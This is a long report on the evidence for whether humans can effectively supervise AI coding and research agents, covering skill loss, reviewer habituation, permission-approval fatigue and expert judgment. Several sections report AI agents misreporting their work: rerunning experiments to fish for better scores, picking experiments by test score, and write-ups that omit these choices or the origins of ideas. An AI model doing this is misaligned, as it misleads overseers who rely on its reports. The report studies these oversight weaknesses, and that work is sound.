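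The quiz tested the abilities that Shen and Tamkin thought a supervisor of AI needs most. It left out code writing because anyone can look up syntax. The gap between the groups was largest in debugging, which meant finding and explaining an error, and smallest in code reading. They hadn't planned this comparison in advance, but the result makes sense because both groups had code to read, while the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

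Screen recordings showed that people in the AI group used the assistant in six different ways.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
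| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people who had no AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. Asking a few questions might not be enough to move someone from the bottom half to the top, because the developers chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and only two people used the most successful method.

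The four developers who handed their errors to the AI took longer than anyone else and learned the least, even though they sent the assistant many questions. A researcher who asks one agent to check another's work, and asks again when something still looks wrong, is doing much the same thing. She may get a correct program and still not know why the first one was wrong.

The study lasted about an hour, and Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz straight afterwards, so the results can't show whether the gap would close after a month on the job. Participants used a chat assistant running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Anthropic expects coding agents to have a stronger effect. Writing a request to a chat assistant at least made people think about the task, and some spent minutes on a single question.

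Evidence from writing supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Bodkin and colleagues cite a small study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in which people who relied on a language model for their essays remembered less of them and felt less ownership of them. Forgetting an essay does not show that a person has lost the ability to write one.

### Whether people notice what they can't do

People could compensate for missing skills by checking more carefully, if they knew which skills they lacked. Surveys of scientists who program suggest that many wouldn't know. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) questioned 868 of them for *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*. Among those who used AI, the best predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. The survey didn't measure whether the code was correct.

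The same survey also asked scientists to describe one piece of work they had done with AI and how they decided the result was acceptable. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 of these accounts. A little over half mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. These figures are probably somewhat low, since people don't write down everything they do. Scientists also often skipped formal tests before AI arrived. But code can run and still give a wrong answer, and scientists can't always recognise a wrong answer because they often write code to find out something they don't know.

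Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more. People's confidence that they could judge the output was not reliably related to how they said they had judged it. They tended to be more confident if they trusted the tool or thought they could have managed without it. A company therefore can't find out whether its staff can still review agents' work by asking them. It has to test them without AI, which is hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings.

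### Whether reviewing needs the skill of doing

None of these studies tested people on reviewing a colleague's or an agent's research. The nearest evidence is the debugging gap, which suggests that reviewing and doing are different skills, but that people learn a good part of reviewing by doing the work themselves. A reviewer needs to have seen many ways code goes wrong, even if she can't write it quickly, and people see those mostly when their own code fails.

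People may also be able to learn this by studying an agent's work closely. The two developers who questioned the assistant about its code did very well, and Casner's more attentive pilots kept better track of where they were than the rest. If close study is enough, supervisors could learn what they need on the job. But they would need time to be curious, and an engineer with 160 changes to get through in a week probably doesn't have it.

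How fast the skill fades without practice is also uncertain. The 1971 pilots had lost much of their procedural thinking after four months without flying. Researchers who supervise agents still discuss experiments and read results, so they should lose the skill more slowly. It may also fade unevenly. Casner's pilots could still notice that an instrument was wrong but were weaker at the next steps, such as comparing it with a second instrument. A research reviewer with the same pattern of loss would still sense that a result was odd, but would approve it because they no longer knew how to investigate.

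All these pilots had mastered flying before they stopped practising it. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer apply if airlines cut back that first training. AI research could soon have many researchers who never learned to work without AI. Suppose a company replaces a fifth of its researchers every year and every newcomer has learned to do research with agents. People who never did the work by hand would make up 49% of the staff after three years and 67% after five. They would reach those shares sooner if the company were growing. But if people direct or review AI research for only a few more years, most reviewers throughout that period will have learned by hand, and fading skill will be the bigger worry.

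Nobody has followed such a generation through its training and tested it at the end. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer cohorts of learners practise in a style that fits AI use, but its tests don't establish that AI caused the change. In medicine there is some evidence the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better afterwards than those who had trained without it. The sample is very small, but the result is plausible, because a trainee with AI still moves the camera, looks at the bowel and decides what to remove. The AI points out things she might have missed, as a teacher would. Shen and Tamkin's assistant, however, could do the whole task, and a third of the developers eventually let it do all the coding.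 Research agents are much more like that assistant, so the programming result is probably the better guide.

### Which skills overseers can spare

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilots, and they think a shift of attention becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is missing, impaired or misleading. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre put the case for not worrying about lost skills more bluntly, "who cares if more cancer is identified", but also warned that an AI with a bias of its own could repeat its mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised".

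The calculator comparison works for some parts of research, where people can lose a skill and still find out when the machine gets something wrong. One example is the exact syntax that Lin and colleagues would let developers forget. A wrong command usually produces an error message, and an agent can supply the right one. The same goes for formatting data, drawing charts and setting up routine cluster jobs, at least where mistakes are obvious.

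Human overseers need to keep the skills they use to check the agents' work. In research, these include estimating what a result should look like before seeing it, comparing it with a source the agent didn't produce, and tracing a wrong number back to its cause. Overseers also need to keep track of what the agents have already tried, because otherwise they can't tell a surprising result from an expected one. The pilots' results suggest that people need to use such skills regularly to keep them.

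Tom could have had an agent write the search for leaked test questions, so it wouldn't have mattered if he had forgotten how to write one. But nothing in the agent's summary would have prompted him to ask for the search.

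## Studies of developers supervising AI coding agents

Large numbers of software developers have reviewed code written by AI agents since 2025, and many of their reviews are public on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Researchers can therefore check whether a reviewer who starts out suspicious is still suspicious a hundred pull requests later.

### More approvals and fewer comments

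Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews. A GitHub review can approve a change, ask for revisions or just comment, so a low approval rate doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the rest.

Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in their first tenth and 42.4% in their last. They requested alterations in 5.6% of reviews, down from 11.2%, and their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and didn't change for the rest.

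In January 2025, reviewers in these projects approved 37.8% of human-written changes and 30.7% of agent-written ones. By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, while the rate for agent-written changes had risen to about ten points above that. Greater leniency alone doesn't explain the rise, because it would have raised approval of human-written changes too. Nor does the size of the agents' changes, which hadn't become smaller.

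### Earned trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good and reasonably asked for less proof. They may have approved code to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have stopped looking closely because of habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something repeated.

The evidence that workload affects approval is thin. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each reviewer's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. But longer waits weren't reliably associated with more approval, and the wait includes the time before the reviewer opened the request.

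Yu and colleagues favour habit over trust as the explanation for rising approval rates, because reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that a reviewer who had come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. This seems wrong, because a good change gives a reviewer less to comment on, so approvals and comments would move in opposite directions even if she read every line. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent should also check it less, since she has other work to do.

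Better code could therefore explain both trends, and the companies behind the agents did update them during 2025. Yu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this explanation. First, people who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by nine or ten percentage points each. Such similar increases would be unlikely if only one agent had improved, but all three may have improved. Second, approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it followed the date. But each reviewer's count rises over time, and half the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

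Reviewers may also have become better at giving instructions. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the change. Developers who have learned to describe tasks clearly will get more changes worth approving.

A measure of code quality would settle the question, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge they lack one. Suppose a reviewer approves 28 of her first 100 changes and 42 of a later 100. That record is consistent with perfect judgment both times, if 28 changes in the first batch and 42 in the second were sound. It is also consistent with at least 14 mistaken approvals in the later batch, if only 28 changes were sound in each.

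Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined the wording of comments in the same 11,429 reviews for signs that reviewers were drifting into habit, which might make their comments vaguer, perhaps before their approvals rose. They measured the variety of the vocabulary, the information per word, the references to specific pieces of code, and whether each comment included a request for action. None of these declined. The average comment was 17.6 words long at the start and 17.5 at the end. Individual reviewers' comments did change, but in different directions, and approvals tended to shift before any change in how technical the comments were.

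People wrote fewer comments, but their comments were as specific as before. This counts somewhat against the idea that reviewers gradually pay less attention to everything. But it is consistent with a reviewer who reads half the requests properly and approves the rest without checking them, because those approvals leave no comments to analyse. A company that tried to detect such approvals from the language of its reviews would miss them for the same reason.

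### How the code held up

Other researchers have measured what happened to agents' code after people merged it, though the reviewers were not the same. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of merged agent-written changes needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human-written ones. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran an automated code checker on 1,210 bug fixes by agents and concluded that being merged was not a reliable sign of good code. Most of the new problems were "code smells", patterns that tend to make a program hard to maintain.

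Agents also differ in how often developers undo their changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), an analysis of 26,283 merged changes, found that developers undid Codex's changes within 90 days about half as often as people's, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were indistinguishable from the rate for people. If reviewers had been adjusting their trust to results, approval should have risen most for Codex. In Yu and colleagues' data, it rose by 9.1 points for Copilot and only 1.8 for Codex. But only 51 people had reviewed enough of Codex's changes to be included, and the true figure for Codex could be anywhere from a fall of six points to a rise of nearly ten.

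The best evidence that lighter review did no harm comes from a private business software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company. Output per person had nearly doubled by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Each reviewer handled about twice as many requests, automated reviewers soon covered more requests than people did, and people increasingly approved without commenting. Yet the rates at which engineers undid or fixed merged changes stayed flat.

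This is roughly what one would expect if the reviewers' trust was justified. It isn't conclusive, because the number of changes doubled, so a flat rate still means about twice as many bad ones. Automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people no longer caught. And engineers can't undo a fault until someone notices it, and people who read less code probably notice fewer faults. But if careful human review had been catching many serious faults in 2024, its decline should have had a visible effect, and He and colleagues looked for one in the obvious places.

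Public projects may have become stricter about review. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. The trend Agarwal and colleagues found is compatible with Yu's, though they regard the two as opposites. A project can start requiring a review for every change while each reviewer does less per review.

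Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such results can reverse with a reasonable change in method. For example, agents' changes get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer. To explain the numbers, they analysed a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. They concluded that the team's expertise and the way it organises reviews determine whether review gets better or worse, rather than AI itself. Since their material consists of developers' opinions, this is a theory for others to test.

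### Reviews in AI projects

Most of these studies covered software of every kind, but Bodkin and colleagues looked at public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the three quarters up to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. At least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI, and the true share is surely higher because developers don't have to disclose AI use.

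The share of ordinary contributors' changes that another person reviewed held steady at about 80% for changes without visible AI use. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with visible AI use, but this gap vanished when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others.

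The drop in comments per line looks less like indifference when the increase in code is taken into account. If contributors submit 2.83 times as much code and reviewers comment at 36% to 46% of the old rate per line, the total number of comments is 1.0 to 1.3 times what it was. This calculation is rough because it combines a figure for typical contributors with one for all changes, but it suggests that reviewers are putting in about as much effort as before and spreading it over nearly three times as much code. This is the volume problem, and it would occur even if no reviewer became complacent. Part of the drop may also be harmless, if agents write longer code for the same job.

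Automated accounts received much less review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had at least 300 pull requests merged in some quarter. The share of these accounts' changes that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%, or to about 40% when the researchers counted only projects active throughout. Only 3% to 7% of their changes received any comment on a line of code, compared with 20% to 26% for everyone else. Some of this is sensible, because an account can reach that volume by updating version numbers, which doesn't need much supervision. But an AI company that runs agents around the clock has many accounts like these, and some of them do research.

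### Faults that pass the tests

Experiments can supply the missing measure of quality because the researchers plant the faults themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a fault that the tests missed in the other two. The researchers had warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

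Participants fixed ten of the 36 hidden faults in the first three tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed 18 of 35 in the last three. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 attempts.

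| What people did about the hidden fault | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault and didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault and failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a well-aimed test | 26 |
| Fixed it by reading and editing the code | 2 |

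Few of these people were rubber-stamping the way Priya did. In 65 of the 71 attempts they did more than they had to. Their most common failure was not knowing what to look for, and telling them to check more carefully would not have helped much. They checked about as often in the second round as in the first, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better.

Programming skill seemed to matter more than practice with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. These percentages are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they are consistent with the view that people learn to review work partly by doing it.

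People who found the fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing it. Even those who missed the fault spent longer on a single function than Priya did on 4,000 lines.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence that a single success can restore trust. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the overall rates are a poor guide to how often people would miss faults in other code.

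### Checking the program instead of the code

Developers who work with agents also check the running program more often than the code. Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, watched 11 students program for two 20-minute sessions each while a headset recorded their brain activity (EEG). In one session, a chat assistant answered questions and suggested code, but left any edits to the students. In the other, an agent edited the files directly. With the chat assistant, students read the code in 62% to 73% of the intervals between requests. With the agent, they read the code in 29% to 34% of intervals and looked at the running program in 83%.

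Optimists about automation describe this move to a higher level, and it can work, as when Weber found her grading system's worst defect by using the system. It works less well for faults that don't show in use. Tom's data filter ran without errors and raised the score, so someone judging it by its behaviour would have been pleased with it.

The brain recordings suggested that the agent didn't make the work less demanding. A measure of mental load was higher with the agent than with the chat assistant, and a measure of motivation stayed close to neutral with the agent even when students worked on their own projects. Schutz and colleagues call this loss of investment "interest atrophy", but the evidence for it is limited. The recordings for the agent on students' own projects came from three people. Each student also used the agent on one kind of project and the assistant on the other, so nobody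 tried both on the same code. The change in what students looked at is better established, since it was large and statistically reliable despite the small group.

### Approving what agents do

An agent can do harm before anyone sees its code, for example by running a command that deletes data or reading a file of passwords, and the pull request may show no trace of this. Many tools therefore ask the developer to approve such actions one by one. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 105 of them said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of those 105, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, so careful code review apparently doesn't guarantee attention to permission requests. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily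 be chance.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who allowed agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny and used no more safeguards than others. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for how much and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

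How much autonomy an agent got depended far more on the developer than on the task. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for about 2%. If the same holds in an AI company, a risky experiment may get close supervision or hardly any, depending on who runs it.

These habits are self-reported, and people probably describe themselves as more careful than they are. The sample also doesn't represent developers in general, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, careless or otherwise unsuitable.

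Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, at one point in each session, replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

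Performance fell with fatigue, as Turan's model assumes, but even early in a session Anthropic's testers did worse than the model's exhausted reviewer. They had less reason to care than real developers, because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check it had built. But 1,053 people is a large sample, and developers would have to be far more careful than the testers to raise the 13.6% rate enough to provide a safeguard.

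Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, but this is weak evidence of how carefully they review them, since most requests are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, so they evidently do push back when asked about something they understand and care about. A rejection may reflect only a difference of taste, but it still shows that the user read the plan.

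### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to see how supervision changes with experience. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the moment Claude starts until it stops or the user stops it.)

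Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving each step as they gain experience and instead watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise, because someone who isn't answering a question every few seconds can think about whether the whole approach makes sense. By Turan's reasoning, she will also have more attention left for when it matters. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they worked this way, and their most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task.

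The same numbers could also come from people who supervise less, because a rise in interruptions doesn't have to mean a rise in supervision. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns approvals off, she can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions should rise even if she is less attentive than before. Suppose a turn contains four requests, a number chosen only for illustration, and a new user refuses 3% of them. She refuses at least one request in 11.5% of turns and interrupts in another few per cent, so she intervenes in about 16% of turns. An experienced user who has turned approvals off and interrupts in 9% of turns intervenes little more than half as often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded, more sceptically, that experienced users don't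 intervene much more often.

Experienced users also differ from new ones in ways unrelated to habit. They liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks, which need more correction. Data from Anthropic's own staff offer some support for the company's view. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled while their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less was appropriate if Claude did need less help.

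Telling skill from complacency requires knowing whether people interrupt at the right moments. A skilled supervisor stops the agent when it is about to make a mistake and otherwise leaves it alone, while a complacent one interrupts when she happens to look up or when the mistake has become obvious. Anthropic's figures include the number of interruptions, but not how many of the agent's mistakes passed without one.

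### From public projects to AI companies

AI companies differ from the projects in these studies in ways that affect the results. People who maintain public software often review work from strangers, in their spare time, and can ignore a request they don't like. Researchers at an AI company know their colleagues. They may read more carefully because they are paid to review, but they may also approve more readily because they share a deadline with those colleagues.

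GitHub also records only what people type. A researcher who has spent an hour planning an experiment with an agent may approve the code without commenting and still understand it well. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither a fall in comments nor a steady rate of them proves how well people understand the code. Companies may increasingly replace code review with other ways of following the work, and public review records can't show whether those are effective.

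The review records are old for this field. Yu's reviewers worked with the agents of early 2025, and even at the end they approved less than half of the agents' changes. Reviewers in late 2026 see much better code, so they have more reason to trust it and fewer faults to practise finding. Their habits could have changed a lot since then, in either direction.

The company that He and colleagues studied is a closer match, with paid staff, pressure from management and AI-written code almost everywhere. But it sells customer-support software to other businesses, and when that software breaks, somebody complains. A flawed experiment may produce no complaint, so a steady rate of repairs would be much less reassuring in a research group than at this company.

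The shortage of reading time should carry over to AI research, because it depends on the amount of code and the number of people, and the amount of code has grown even faster at Anthropic than in the public AI projects. Faults that pass their tests should also be hard to spot, and may be harder to spot in research, where there is often no correct answer to test against. The rates in these studies can't carry over, but an AI company could measure its own, since it knows who approved each change, keeps the agents' logs and sometimes learns later that a change was faulty. It could compare the faults in each reviewer's first hundred approvals with those in their latest hundred, the comparison Yu and colleagues needed but couldn't make.

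## Whether experts can judge research done by AI

A developer who suspects that a billing program ignores refunds can check with one test. Research is harder to judge because its conclusions may be wrong even when the code does exactly what its author intended. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method beats the old one, but it tried 50 settings for the new method and only the default setting for the old one, so the comparison is unfair. Or suppose it tested both methods on arithmetic and concluded that the new one improves reasoning in general. Automated tests won't catch either error, so the reviewer has to know what a fair comparison would look like and what conclusions the result can support.

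### Measured results and arguments

Some research is much easier to judge than other research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates empirical alignment research, where experiments give feedback on whether an idea is working, from conceptual research, which rests mostly on argument. He expects the empirical kind to be easier to evaluate and therefore easier to automate safely.

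An empirical question might be whether a training method makes a model lie less often on 1,000 test questions. A conceptual one might be whether a model that never lies on those questions would stay honest when it could gain something by lying and nobody would find out. Experiments can help answer the second question too, but someone has to argue about whether their results apply to a situation people can't test.

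Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical work will help people with the conceptual problems, and he thinks they have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work. Their reason is that alignment research includes many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear success criteria and are therefore hard to supervise. They and Carlsmith disagree largely about how much good measurements can help people with questions that nobody knows how to measure.

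A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can eventually judge research on AI's capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, while only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment. That may be right in the long run, but capabilities research also depends on judgement from day to day, because a researcher who has to decide this week whether to believe an experiment can't wait for the revenue.

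Other sciences have the same problem. *PHYRD* (2026), a test of AI on research in theoretical physics, notes that working code or matching numbers can't on their own establish that an analytical argument is valid. A derivation can reach the right result because two errors cancel out.

### What a finished paper leaves out

Even an expert who knows what to look for can't find a fault that the report omits. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a research project and write the paper. They invented a task that the underlying models couldn't have seen before. The systems had to learn a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others.

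They checked whether AI systems chose easy datasets, let test data leak into training, reported only flattering measures of success, or ran many experiments and selected the one with the best test score.

To check for leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset, rather than looking at the test answers, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. A reader who didn't know about the wrong labels would take 100% for an excellent result rather than an impossible one.

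The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst results in training and validation (the checks a researcher makes before the final test) now had the best test score. After the switch, The AI Scientist v2 picked that experiment 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%. Choosing by test score is like sitting an exam five times and reporting only the best mark. The resulting paper looks ordinary because it leaves out the other four experiments.

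Luo and colleagues then measured how well a checker could find each fault, first from the paper alone and then with the code and full project logs as well. For each fault, they used 200 projects, half of which had the fault.

| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
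| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the checker did about as well as chance. Leakage, the fault in Priya and Tom's pull request, was the hardest fault to find from the paper alone and the easiest to find with the logs and code.

The checker was an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these percentages don't measure how well human experts would do. A good scientist would probably do better than chance at spotting a poor choice of datasets, which is visible in the paper. But even an expert can't find four experiments that the paper doesn't mention, so human reviewers probably need the logs too.

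Even with everything available, the checker wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Most projects in ordinary work are sound, so many of its warnings there would be false. If 10 projects in 100 had a fault, the checker would flag about eight of those and 27 of the other 90, making more than three quarters of its warnings false. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults themselves and altered the logs to match, so the logs were always accurate. Logs would be less helpful for checking the work of an agent that wrote false ones.

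### Judges who already knew the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI research graded by about the best-qualified judges available. They took the central question of each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and had people who wrote the paper grade the result as they would a submission to a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and further credit for running experiments.

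The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and supplied code that reproduced every result. Both papers got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The worst faults were in the reasoning. In the second project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". In the first project, David Africa found the experimental choices "bizarre" and thought the traits the agent studied looked hand-picked. A reviewer who only reran the code would not have found any of these faults, because every number would have been confirmed.

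Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no significant reward hacking, so the reviewers were catching honest mistakes. If anything, the agents gave up too quickly on their more exciting claims, rejecting them after small, weak experiments. The reviewers also complained about the writing, which Africa described as "dense and heavily hedged". A reader who has to search for what an agent did has less time to judge it.

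Automated reviewers had already raised many of the same objections. In about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The human experts were better at judging which faults mattered most, and this may be where expertise is hardest to replace.

The experiment doesn't show that experts can tell good AI research from bad, since both papers were bad and a reviewer who rejected everything would have judged them correctly. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had spent months on a different approach to the same question, so they might have been unfair to a good paper that used another approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. This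 strengthens the evidence for the agents' weaknesses but adds little evidence about the reviewers' ability to judge research.

Experts who know less about the exact question are much less dependable, even when they judge work by people. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. So human review of human research is a low standard. A researcher at an AI company who has thought about a problem before giving it to an agent is probably better placed than a conference reviewer, but she rarely has months of her own results to compare with the agent's.

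Experts can also be wrong about where an agent is likely to fail. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for predictions. Nine of the 11 who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. Reviewers with an outdated idea of agents' weaknesses may spend their time checking the engineering.

### Write-ups that mislead without lying

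The agents in a test by Epoch AI were less honest than those in the Kirgis experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models to invent a training technique and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% once the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

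Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the models failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Suppose a useless method's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, a single run will show no gain, but the best of ten will show a gain of about 1.5 points. Fable 5 wrote during its work that some of its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own.

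The write-ups also described new mechanisms in great detail without making clear that these did little or came from existing work. Owen and Bye say the descriptions weren't directly untrue. This is harder for a reviewer to deal with than a false number, because she can check every sentence and still be misled.

The researchers did find out, so expert review worked. But they had to check each result by hand and read the models' transcripts, and they already had a human method for comparison. The reviewer of a truly new idea would have nothing to compare it with. She would have to ask how many runs the agent made to get a score and repeat the best one a few times herself. This would expose a lucky result, but it would use up some of the computing and time that the agent was supposed to save.

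A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by adapting the human method, which it had probably seen in training. It didn't mention where the idea came from. A reviewer needs to know the literature to catch this omission, since the method may work well.

### When the experts are wrong

An AI's answer can also be better than experts supposed. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics that might each take a world expert about a day, and an automatic grader compared the final answers with human solutions. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 right. The grader first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

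A reviewer who had trusted the human solutions would have rejected correct work. Experts can therefore err by rejecting good work as well as by approving bad work, and a team that counts every rejection as good oversight will miss the first kind of error. The physicists could settle their disagreement because a calculation has a right answer and they could go through it line by line. This process works less well when the model and the human make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

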